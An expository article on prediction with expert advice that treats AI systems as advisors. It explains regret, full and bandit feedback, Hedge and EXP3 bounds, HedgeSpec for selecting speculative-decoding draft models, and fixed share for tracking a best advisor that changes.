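# Regret guarantees for choosing among AI advisors whose reliability cannot be checked

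## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning theory, the part of machine learning theory that studies decisions an agent makes one after another as evidence arrives. In each round, the agent must act on a recommendation from one of several sources without knowing which of them are good. The problem is whether it can do almost as well as the best source without ever being told which source that is. Researchers have proved that it can under some conditions, with a numerical bound on how far it falls short, and that it cannot under others.

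Researchers call the sources "experts", which is a little misleading because the mathematics doesn't require an expert to know anything, and even a coin can be one. "Advisor" is more neutral and covers anything whose recommendations the agent can follow, including a person, a fixed rule, a forecasting program or an AI system. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023), the advisors are models of the environment that a human operator gives to a learning agent while it is running.

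### Loss and regret

Suppose a bakery owner asks three AI systems every evening how many loaves to bake for the next day. Each system recommends a number, and the owner follows one of the recommendations. The next day's demand determines the loss of every recommendation, whether or not the owner followed it. The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly the recommendation turned out, based here on some mixture of unsold bread and customers who left with nothing.

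The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, but how serious a given loss is depends on what 1 stands for. An average excess loss of 0.05 is a nuisance if 1 stands for a bad day's trade, but it could be ruinous if 1 stands for bankruptcy, since the loss on nearly every ordinary day is then close to 0.

Here are five days of it.

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Agent follows | Agent's loss |
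|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | A | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | C | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | C | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | | 2.3 |

The best advisor in hindsight is the one with the smallest total loss, which is B with 1.6. Regret is the agent's total loss minus that figure: 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7. Time-average regret divides the regret by the number of rounds, counting every round equally, so here it is 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. In symbols, with $T$ rounds, $\ell_t(i)$ for the loss of advisor $i$ in round $t$, and $i_t$ for the advisor that the agent follows in that round,

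$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i_t) \; - \; \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i).$$

The phrase "in hindsight" matters because an agent cannot know at the start which advisor will finish best. After two rounds, C had the lowest total loss, 0.5, against 0.7 for B and 1.1 for A, and B took the lead only in round 3.

Regret also compares the agent with the best single advisor over the whole run, not with the best choice on each day. This standard is attainable because it is less demanding. Picking the lowest loss in every row would have given a total loss of only 0.5 and a regret of −1.1, but no strategy can guarantee a result close to that. Suppose a coin flip decides each day which of two advisors gets loss 0 and which gets loss 1. Every strategy then has an expected total loss of half the number of rounds, while the lowest losses in the rows add up to zero.

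The goal is a vanishing guarantee, meaning that a strategy's time-average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever the losses are. Total regret may still grow. If it never exceeds $\sqrt{T}$, it can reach 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, but the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average does not go to zero, and the agent has in the relevant sense failed to learn.

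For such a guarantee, *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) requires the worst-case time-average regret, taken over every adversary that might set the losses, to tend to zero. One bound therefore has to hold for all adversaries at once. A much weaker guarantee would be that the average eventually vanishes on each sequence of losses, after a wait that varies by sequence and that the agent cannot know. The paper's definition also lets the agent use a different strategy for each number of rounds $T$, which amounts to telling it $T$ in advance.

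### Four things "cannot check" can mean

An agent may be unable to check its advisors in several different senses, and the answer to the main question depends on which one applies.

The bakery is the easiest case. Its owner cannot tell beforehand which system is reliable, but by closing time she knows how many loaves she could have sold. She can then work out what each of the three numbers would have cost her, so she sees all fifteen losses in the table. This is full feedback, and it allows a guarantee of vanishing average regret with no further assumptions about the advisors.

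Suppose a company asks three AI systems to write an advertising email and can send only one of the drafts. It learns how many customers replied to that email but nothing about how the other two would have done. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which shows a payout only when the player pulls its lever. An agent with bandit feedback sees only the last column of the table. It knows that it lost 2.3 but not that B's total was 1.6, so it cannot compute its regret. A vanishing guarantee still exists, but it allows more regret because the agent has to keep trying advisors that look worse to find out whether they are.

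Sometimes an agent can learn the outcome only at a cost or after a delay. A taxpayer can pay an accountant to verify some of an AI system's answers, but not all of them, and a bank that took advice on a ten-year loan may wait ten years to learn whether the advice was good. A check that the agent must pay for is called a query. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the standard textbook of the field, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) prove that the best attainable time-average regret with queries depends on how many outcomes the agent buys, not on how many rounds it plays. An agent that checks fifty outcomes over ten thousand rounds learns about as much as one that plays only fifty rounds and checks every outcome.

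Sometimes the agent never learns the outcome. Suppose a historian asks AI advisors which of two candidates wrote an anonymous letter, and no further evidence will ever turn up. The historian's records will be the same whichever advisor is right, so no rule based on them can favour the better one. In such cases there is no guarantee unless the agent has something more, such as a justified assumption about the advisors or a judge it can trust.

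A single user can be in several of these positions at once. A programmer who asks for code sees immediately whether it runs, has to pay for a proper security review, and may never hear about a flaw that nobody exploited.

### Why there is no probability model

The obvious statistical approach is to treat past rounds as a sample and estimate each advisor's error rate from them. Classical prediction theory does something similar. It assumes that outcomes come from a stationary random process, meaning one whose probabilities do not change over time, and judges a prediction rule by its expected loss under that process. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi drop this assumption and allow outcomes to come from any mechanism, including one that reacts to the agent. Without probabilities, there is no expected loss to judge the agent by, so they compare its loss with the losses of the advisors whose recommendations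 it receives.

*How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, takes the same approach to yes-or-no predictions. It subtracts the best expert's mistakes from the algorithm's expected mistakes and assumes nothing about where the sequence comes from. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) replaces the best advisor with the best single probability distribution in hindsight, but its regret is still the difference from a fixed benchmark on the worst possible outcome sequence.

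An AI advisor's error rate can change, which is a practical reason not to rely on it. If a provider replaces the model behind a product, or the user starts asking harder questions, a record of 95% correct answers in the spring is weak evidence about the autumn. A bound that holds for every sequence of losses still holds after such changes, although the benchmark is weaker if no single advisor stays good throughout. When error rates are steady, however, methods that assume this can often learn faster than the worst-case bound suggests.

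"Every sequence" can still mean two things. In the simpler case, the sequence is fixed in advance: all the losses are set before the first round, and nothing the agent does changes them. Weather is the usual example, since it doesn't depend on whose forecast anyone followed. In the other case, the sequence is responsive, so the outcome of a round may depend on what the agent did in earlier rounds. Examples are prices in a market where the agent trades and the behaviour of a competitor who is watching the agent.

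Even a sequence fixed in advance can defeat an agent that never randomises. Suppose one advisor always says "rain" and the other always says "dry". Anyone who knows the agent's rule can write out beforehand a run of weather in which the agent is wrong every day, so it loses $T$ over $T$ days. Exactly one advisor is wrong each day, so the better of them loses at most $T/2$, and the agent's regret is at least $T/2$. The average regret per day is therefore at least one half, however large $T$ is. The agent can avoid this by choosing its advisor at random, with probabilities that it computes from the record. An opponent may know the probabilities but not the draw. Results in this field are therefore usually about expected loss, where the expectation is only over the agent's random choices.

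Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider agents with full feedback whose probabilities depend only on past outcomes, not on which advisors they drew earlier. For these agents, a bound on expected regret that holds for every fixed sequence also holds for responsive ones. Hedge, which follows each advisor with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the advisor's past loss, is such an agent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's actual loss exceeds its expected loss by at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln(1/\delta)}$. For 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 152, or 0.015 per round. An agent with bandit feedback does not meet the condition on probabilities, because its own draws determine which outcomes it sees.

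On a responsive sequence, ordinary regret still compares the agent's losses with B's losses in the history that actually took place. Had the agent followed B from the start, a responsive world might have produced a different history, in which B did better or worse. Policy regret takes this into account, while ordinary regret ignores it.

### Discounting

Time-average regret gives round 1 and round 10,000 the same weight. An agent may have reason not to, and the usual device is a discount factor, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a round shrinks with each step away from the present. The present round has weight 1, the next one along has $\gamma$, the one after that $\gamma^2$, and so on. However long this continues, the weights add up to no more than

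$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

and this sum is the effective horizon. A factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 rounds, 0.99 gives 100, and 0.999 gives 1,000. It is not a cut-off. With a factor of 0.99 the nearest 100 rounds carry about 63% of the total weight, and the rest lies further out. But it is a fair measure of how many rounds count.

Discounting affects guarantees because it limits how far averaging can reduce the effect of one bad round. Over 10,000 equally weighted rounds, one bad round moves the average by at most 0.0001. With a discount factor of 0.99 and weights scaled to sum to 1, a bad round in the present moves it by 0.01, even if the agent runs forever. Past-discounted regret gives more weight to recent rounds, while future-discounted regret gives more weight to rounds that are coming soon.

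### Where the problem came from, and why AI advisors fit it

The problem predates its study in machine learning, and one root is a theorem in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) about repeated games in which each round gives the player a list of payoffs instead of a single one. The theorem gives the condition under which a player can force the average of those lists towards a target set, whatever the opponent does. For a closed convex target, the player must be able to find, for any flat boundary with the whole target on one side, a random choice of action that keeps the expected payoff on that side. *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999) builds on this result to study regret. If the list contains the agent's regret towards each of its options, and the target is the set of lists with no positive entry, then forcing the average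 towards the target means having no regret in the long run.

Hart and Mas-Colell trace that goal to a 1957 paper by the statistician James Hannan, and a strategy that achieves it is now called "Hannan-consistent". Hannan had been a weather forecaster for the US Army in the Second World War, and Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, find it curious that his later strategies apply to selecting the best forecaster. Few people noticed the work at the time, which Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute partly to his "cryptic writing style and notation". Computer scientists rediscovered it in the 1990s.

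The setting these authors studied closely fits AI advisors, though none of them had AI systems in mind. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that an expert can be "a black box of unknown computational power", possibly with private information. Someone who consults a commercial AI system is dealing with roughly this kind of expert. The user sees a recommendation and perhaps an explanation, but not the process that produced either, and may not know what data the system was trained on. Regret theory can be applied without this knowledge, because it requires only a recommendation and, eventually, a loss.

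The theory treats two advisors with the same losses as interchangeable, even if one reasons carefully and the other has been lucky, because it can use only their losses. Regret is also measured only against the advisors the agent has. If three AI systems trained on much the same text all recommend the same wrong thing, each has a loss of 1, the agent has a loss of 1, and the agent's regret for that round is zero.

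## When every advisor can be scored afterwards

Suppose that each advisor answers yes-or-no questions and that the agent learns the right answer after every round. If one advisor is never wrong, the agent can ignore every advisor that has made a mistake and follow the majority of the rest. Each mistake by the agent then removes at least half of the remaining advisors, so with ten advisors the agent makes at most three mistakes. This rule fails if every advisor is sometimes wrong, because the agent eventually has no advisors left to follow.

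Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) solved this in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* by reducing a mistaken advisor's influence instead of removing the advisor. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1. The agent adds up the weights behind "yes" and behind "no" and goes with the larger total. If that answer is wrong, the agent multiplies the weight of each advisor who gave it by a fixed factor below 1, such as one half.

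The number of mistakes then has a limit, which follows from watching the total weight. Whenever the agent errs, at least half of the total was on the wrong side, and halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total. With $N$ advisors and $M$ mistakes by the agent, the total is at most $N(3/4)^M$. An advisor with $m$ mistakes still has a weight of at least $(1/2)^m$, and one advisor's weight cannot exceed the total, so

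$$M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

The number of advisors hardly matters here compared with the factor of 2.41. If the best of ten advisors is wrong in 20% of 10,000 rounds, the agent may be wrong in 48% of them, which is barely better than tossing a coin. A milder penalty brings the factor closer to 2 but never below it.

No other deterministic rule can guarantee a factor better than 2 either, because of the rain-and-dry argument from the first section. Alternating weather is enough to make weighted majority err twice as often as each advisor. Suppose the weights are equal on the first day and the agent picks "rain". The day is dry, so the weight of "rain" falls to one half. On the second day the agent picks "dry" and it rains, which makes the weights equal again. If this continues for 10,000 days, the agent is wrong every day and each advisor is wrong on only 5,000. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic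 and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives a version for any number of options, in which every deterministic agent has a regret of at least $T/2$.

Littlestone and Warmuth removed the factor of 2 by randomising. Their second algorithm keeps the weights but follows one advisor, drawn with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, its expected rate of mistakes can come as close as one likes to the best advisor's rate.

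### Hedge and its bound

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method from right and wrong answers to any loss between 0 and 1. They introduce it with a gambler who divides a fixed stake among his friends at the races, according to how well each has been doing. Dividing the stake and drawing one friend at random come to the same thing in expectation. They named the algorithm Hedge, and its usual form today has three steps:

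1. Before the first round, give every advisor a weight of 1.
2. In each round, follow an advisor drawn with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, multiply each advisor's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss in that round.

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the agent shifts probability away from an advisor that does badly. With $\eta = 1$ and the losses of the three bakery systems, the probabilities after two days are 23% for A, 35% for B and 42% for C. After all five days they are 26%, 53% and 21%. B now has the highest probability because it has the lowest total loss.

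The proof of the bound again limits the total weight from above and below. Here $W_t$ is the total weight before round $t$, $\bar\ell_t$ is the agent's expected loss in that round, $L$ is its expected loss over all rounds, and $L^*$ is the total loss of the best advisor. The best advisor's final weight is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so the final total is at least that large.

For the upper limit, look at how much the total shrinks in one round. The ratio of the new total to the old one is an average of the factors $e^{-\eta \ell}$, weighted by the agent's own probabilities:

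$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)} \;\le\; e^{-\eta \bar\ell_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality is a standard one, Hoeffding's lemma. If all the advisors had the same loss, the ratio would be exactly $e^{-\eta \bar\ell_t}$. The extra $\eta^2/8$ allows for the spread between them, and it can be that small because a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most one quarter. So whenever the agent expects a large loss, the total weight has to fall a lot. Multiplying the ratios over $T$ rounds, starting from $W_1 = N$, and comparing the result with the lower limit gives

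$$e^{-\eta L^*} \le N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the cost of starting out ignorant, and a faster learning rate reduces it. The second is the cost of overreacting to single rounds, and a faster rate increases it. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives

$$L - L^* \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

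For ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.043 and the bound is 107, or 0.011 per round. In the earlier case, where the best advisor is wrong 20% of the time, the expected error rate is now guaranteed to be at most 21%, instead of 48%. The bound grows slowly with the number of advisors, to 186 for a thousand and 263 for a million. The time needed is more of a problem, because a bakery that used ten systems once a day would take 27 years to reach 10,000 rounds. After its first hundred days the bound is still 0.107 per day, and it falls to 0.05 after about 460 days.

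This choice of $\eta$ requires the agent to know $T$ in advance. An agent that doesn't know $T$ can instead lower $\eta$ over time. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a single schedule with regret of at most $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for every $T$. In the example, this raises the bound from 107 to 152, which seems reasonable given that the agent no longer needs to know when the advice will stop.

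Knowing something about the advisors helps too. Freund and Schapire prove a bound of $\sqrt{2\tilde L \ln N} + \ln N$ for an agent that knows beforehand that the best advisor's total loss will be at most $\tilde L$. If the agent knows nothing and has to set $\tilde L$ to 10,000, this is 217, about twice the bound above. If it knows that some advisor will lose no more than 100, the bound is only 24. They also allow unequal starting weights, so an agent can give more weight to an advisor it expects to do well. With half of the starting weight on that advisor and the learning rate as before, the proof above bounds the regret towards it by 70 and towards each of the other nine by 121, so a wrong guess does not raise the bound very much.

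### Why no algorithm does much better

Suppose each advisor tosses a fair coin in every round to decide whether its loss is 0 or 1. Over 10,000 rounds, every strategy has an expected loss of 5,000, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. With ten advisors, the luckiest finishes about 77 below that on average. Regret compares the agent with this advisor, so every strategy has an expected regret of about 77, and there must be at least one sequence of losses on which its regret is that high. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 107, so no strategy can improve on that guarantee by more than about 30.

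The gap shrinks as $N$ and $T$ grow. Orabona and Pál (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice*, prove a lower bound of this kind that holds for finite $N$ and $T$ and approaches $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ when both are large. A sharper proof about Hedge cannot close the gap that remains for ten advisors. According to Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, an adversary can force the regret of the standard multiplicative-weights method, of which Hedge is a form, up to $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. Even if the agent varies its learning rate in any way it likes, the adversary can still force two thirds of that regret.

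In the coin example, no advisor is better than the others, so the agent has missed nothing. Its regret comes entirely from being compared with an advisor that got lucky. When one advisor is better by a steady margin, the bound is too pessimistic. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* points out that even a crude rule, following the advisor with the best record so far, can then have regret that stops growing. However, that rule has no guarantee on worst-case sequences.

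### When the agent sees only the loss it took

With bandit feedback the agent cannot carry out the third step of Hedge, because it doesn't know the losses of the advisors it didn't follow. EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", replaces the missing losses with estimates. If the agent followed advisor $i$, which it did with probability $p_t(i)$, it records

$$\tilde\ell_t(i) = \frac{\ell_t(i)}{p_t(i)},$$

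and it records 0 for everyone else. It then updates the weights as Hedge does.

Dividing an advisor's loss by the probability of following it makes up for the 0s recorded when it isn't followed. Say the company from the first section sends system C's draft with probability 0.2, and C's loss would be 0.6. One time in five the company records 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and four times in five it records 0, so the average is 0.6, C's actual loss. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It also keeps the agent exploring, because only the advisor it follows can lose weight, and the others gain probability by comparison.

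The estimates are right on average but erratic. A loss of 0.6 can show up as 3, or as 60 if the probability was 0.01. In the proof, the squares of the estimates, averaged with the agent's probabilities, can come to as much as $N$ per round in expectation, whereas the squares of true losses never exceed 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi arrive at

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N T}{2},$$

which is $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$ at the best learning rate. For ten advisors and 10,000 rounds this is 679, or 0.068 per round.

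That is 6.3 times the bound for Hedge. A factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2, comes from the missing feedback. The remaining factor of 2 comes from a cruder inequality, which the proof needs because the estimates have no upper limit. EXP3 needs 400,000 rounds to bring its guarantee down to the 0.011 per round that Hedge reaches in 10,000. With a thousand advisors, EXP3's bound over 10,000 rounds is 11,754, which guarantees nothing because nobody can lose more than 10,000 in that many rounds. Hedge's bound in the same case is 186.

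Other algorithms remove the logarithm from EXP3's bound, but none can remove the $\sqrt{N}$. With ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, the agent follows at least one of them no more than 1,000 times. A thousand trials are hardly enough to tell a success rate of 50% from one of 53%, so the agent may miss an advisor that is 3 points better, which over 10,000 rounds adds about 300 to its regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi turn this argument into a proof that no algorithm can guarantee regret below $\sqrt{TN}/20$. Because the constant is so small, the bound for ten advisors is only 16, less than the 77 from the coins, which also applies to bandit feedback. The bound matters because it grows with $\sqrt{N}$, whereas regret under full feedback grows only with $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

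The 679 is also a bound on the expected regret, for losses fixed in advance, and a single run can go much worse because the estimates vary widely. A modified algorithm, EXP3.P, guarantees a bound for single runs by keeping every probability above a minimum and biasing the estimates. With a 1% chance of failure, the bound is $5.15\sqrt{TN\ln(100N)}$, or 4,280 in the example. That is 0.43 per round, which is too large to reassure most users. The corresponding figure for Hedge is 259, the sum of its expected regret of 107 and the 152 that the first section allowed for bad luck in the draws.

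In many real cases, the agent learns the losses of some of the advisors it didn't follow, but not all. For example, two advisors who recommend the same action have the same loss, so following one reveals the other's. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi mention websites that choose advertisements, where a user who clicks on one would plausibly have clicked on similar ones. The regret then depends roughly on the size of the largest set of options none of which reveals another's loss. An agent that can work out what would have happened had it followed the rejected advice should therefore do so, even if this takes some resources.

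### HedgeSpec: an AI system that can score every candidate

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Not-a-Bandit*, found such an opportunity in the software that runs language models. A large model normally produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model. Speculative decoding speeds this up by having a small "draft" model guess the next few tokens. The large model, called the target, then checks all of them in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The method guarantees that the text has the same probability distribution as if the target had written it alone, so a poor draft model wastes time but doesn't make the text worse.

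Draft models tend to be good at some subjects and bad at others, so the system has to choose which one to use for a given request. Here the draft models are the advisors, and the loss measures how few of their guesses the target accepts. Earlier systems treated this choice as a bandit problem, but Liu and colleagues noticed that this was unnecessary. Once the target has approved a stretch of text, the software can feed the same stretch to all the other draft models and compute how likely the target would have been to accept their guesses, without running the target again.

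Let $\gamma_k$ be the probability that the target accepts a draft model's $k$-th guess if it has accepted the earlier ones, and $K$ the number of guesses per pass. The estimate of how far the draft model would have got is

$$1 + \gamma_1 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 + \dots + \gamma_1\gamma_2\cdots\gamma_K,$$

where the 1 stands for the token that the target itself adds in every pass. With two guesses and acceptance probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 out of a possible 3. The loss is the shortfall as a fraction, here 0.27. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average, even though it uses only the one text that the target actually produced.

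The chosen draft model may fail after two tokens where another would have managed six. The software cannot score the other model until the target has produced more text, and an agent that ignores this can get stuck with an inferior choice. The HedgeSpec system waits for the missing tokens, which delays the scoring. The theorem still guarantees an average regret that shrinks with $\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on $K$. HedgeSpec computes its weights with NormalHedge, a variant of Hedge that has no learning rate to set.

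Scoring takes little time compared with running the target model. A pass through the 8-billion-parameter Llama target took 75.7 milliseconds, while a pass through a draft model took 2.5 and updating the weights took 0.4. Liu and colleagues trained seven specialised draft models for each of three targets and measured the speed on seven kinds of request, including Python, mathematics, medical questions and news summaries. In the table, EAGLE-3 is a single general-purpose draft model, and EXP3Spec and UCBSpec are bandit methods that choose among the same seven specialists as HedgeSpec.

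| Target model | Target alone | EAGLE-3 | EXP3Spec | UCBSpec | HedgeSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1 | 74.3 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 90.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 14.6 | 47.5 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 8.2 | 20.8 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 40.4 |

*Average tokens per second over the seven kinds of request.*

HedgeSpec was between 28% and 40% faster than EXP3Spec. On the Llama model, both bandit methods, which learn about the seven specialists one at a time, were slower than EAGLE-3, a single generalist with no selection to learn. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's shorter answers, which end before the bandit methods have settled on a specialist.

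The comparison with EAGLE-3 is little evidence about regret, though, because regret is measured against the best advisor in the pool. The published figures for Llama also allow a comparison with that advisor. HedgeSpec's accepted runs were 1% to 5% shorter than those of the right specialist for each kind of request, and its speed was 2% to 13% lower, presumably in part because of the time spent on scoring. These results are close to what the theory guarantees, but they are not strictly a test of it, because the experiments handled delays with a rule designed for random losses instead of the rule in the theorem.

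Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick the specialist from the wording of the request. It was right 100% of the time on its test set, but when they added an instruction to write two answers and give the better one, the classifier sent 98% of the medical questions and 90% of the mathematical ones to the wrong specialist. On the medical questions with Qwen-3-8B, HedgeSpec was 2.3 times as fast. This illustrates why an agent might prefer a running score to a judgement of reliability made in advance.

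All this is possible because the target model defines the right answer and the software has to run it anyway. Someone who asks several AI systems for legal advice has no comparable way to score their answers.

### When the environment predicts the draw

The guarantee for Hedge holds even against an opponent who knows the algorithm and sees the probabilities in every round before setting the losses. It fails if the opponent also knows the result of the random draw, because a randomising agent is then as predictable as a deterministic one and the rain-and-dry argument applies again.

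Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, base their objection to regret on a decision problem of this type, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between two options and receives payoffs instead of losses. The first option always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem and 0 otherwise, so an agent that takes the second option gets nothing.

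Suppose a deterministic agent takes the first option in a fraction $q$ of the rounds and so earns an average of $q/2$ per round. Always taking the first option would have paid 1/2 per round, and the second option stood at 1 in a fraction $q$ of the rounds, so the average regret is the larger of 1/2 and $q$, minus $q/2$. This is never below 1/4, however long the agent plays. Worse, an agent reaches 1/4 only by taking the second option, which pays it nothing, in half of the rounds, so it earns only 1/4 per round. An agent that always takes the first option earns the most, 1/2 per round, but has an average regret of 1/2.

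Oesterheld and colleagues grant that the problem goes away if the agent has a source of randomness independent of the environment, and that artificial agents nearly always have one. To predict the random draw, an opponent would need the source code, the exact state of the machine and any unpredictable input, such as a video stream. This seems right in practice, except that software that reuses a known random seed loses this protection.

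They are still not satisfied, because they want a theory of rational choice to assume as little as possible about the decision problem, and they can imagine agents with no independent randomness. They also give an example in which independent randomness is available but minimising regret is still a bad strategy. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$, and option 2 always pays $p/4$ more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because option 2 then pays 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 1/4, the lowest possible income. Policy regret, which lets the payoffs change with the agent's behaviour, would rank the two agents the other way round.

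Philosophers disagree about the right choice in Newcomb's problem, so not everyone will accept this as a refutation. Oesterheld and colleagues instead propose a criterion that doesn't refer to the payoff of an option the agent didn't take. Each advisor, which they call a hypothesis, recommends an option and promises a payoff, and the agent states its own estimate. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed what it earns on average. If an advisor keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent may keep rejecting it only if it also keeps testing it, and the payoffs in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

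An auction satisfies both conditions. In every round, each advisor bids the payoff it promises, up to its current wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual payoff, so an advisor that promises too much runs out of money. A small allowance lets poor advisors bid again. It shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an advisor that recommends the first option and promises 1/2 always delivers that payoff. The agent therefore ends up taking the safe 1/2 in nearly every round, without any randomisation. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove this only in the limit of infinitely many rounds and give no figure for 10,000 rounds to compare with Hedge's 107.

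## When the best advisor changes

Hedge's regret guarantee of 107 over 10,000 rounds compares the agent with one advisor for the whole run. If the best advisor changes, for instance because a provider replaces the model behind a product, an agent can meet that guarantee and still follow bad advice for a long time.

Suppose advisor A has a loss of 0 and advisor B a loss of 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds, and the two swap for the remaining 9,000. The best learning rate for two advisors and 10,000 rounds is 0.0235. At the swap, A's weight is still 1 and B's is $e^{-23.5}$, so the agent follows B with probability 6 in 100 billion. A's weight then falls by 2.3% per round. The probability of following B is still only 0.0008% 500 rounds after the swap, but reaches 9% after 900 rounds, 50% after 1,000 and 91% after 1,100.

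A faster learning rate doesn't help, because the weights depend only on total losses. They become equal when A's total catches up with B's, which takes 1,000 bad rounds at any learning rate. If A had been good for ten times as long, the agent would take ten times as long to leave it.

The guarantee still holds. The agent's expected loss is about 1,030 and B's total loss is 1,000, so the regret is about 30, below the bound of 59 for two advisors. But an agent that followed A for the first 1,000 rounds and then switched to B would have lost nothing.

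### Competing with a sequence of advisors

Switching regret, also called tracking regret, uses this harder benchmark. It compares the agent with the best sequence of advisors $j_1, \dots, j_T$ that changes at most $m$ times:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i_t) \; - \; \min_{j_1,\dots,j_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(j_t).$$

With $m = 0$ this is ordinary regret. With $m = 1$, Hedge's switching regret in the example is 1,030.

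In principle Hedge can solve this problem too, if the agent treats every possible sequence as an advisor of its own. With ten advisors, 10,000 rounds and exactly five switches there are about $5 \times 10^{23}$ sequences. Hedge's bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, so it is a reasonable 522, but no computer could store the weights. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, found an algorithm that does nearly as well with one weight per advisor. They called it fixed share, and it adds one step to Hedge:

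1. Update the weights as Hedge does and divide by their total, which gives each advisor $i$ a share $v_i$.
2. Take a small fraction $\alpha$ of every share and divide what this yields equally among all $N$ advisors, so that the agent follows advisor $i$ in the next round with probability $(1-\alpha)\,v_i + \alpha/N$.

*Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) analyses this version. In the original version, an advisor gets back none of the weight it gives up, and *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that this makes the bound very slightly smaller. With $\alpha = 0$ the algorithm is Hedge, and with $\alpha = 1$ it ignores the advisors' past performance and picks one at random.

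The second step keeps a failing advisor's probability from falling below $\alpha/N$, so it can recover quickly if that advisor becomes the best. In the example, the settings with the best guarantee for one switch are $\alpha = 0.0001$ and a learning rate of 0.096. With these settings, the agent follows B with a probability of 0.05% at the swap, instead of 6 in 100 billion. This probability rises to 11% after 50 rounds, 50% after 71 and 94% after 100. The agent's expected loss over the whole run is about 85, compared with 1,030 for Hedge.

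### The price of a switch

The proof follows the one for Hedge, with two changes. At each switch, the new advisor may start from a probability as low as $\alpha/N$, which costs up to $\ln(N/\alpha)$ where Hedge pays $\ln N$ once at the start. In every other round, the current best advisor gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of its share, at a cost of $\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$. The switching regret that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues derive is therefore at most

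$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln N + m \ln\frac{N}{\alpha} + (T-1-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right] + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best choice of $\alpha$ is $m/(T-1)$, the actual rate of switching. For ten advisors, 10,000 rounds and five switches, the bracket is 56.8, and at the best learning rate the bound is $\sqrt{(10{,}000/2) \times 56.8} = 533$, or 0.053 per round. The total bound without a switch was 107.

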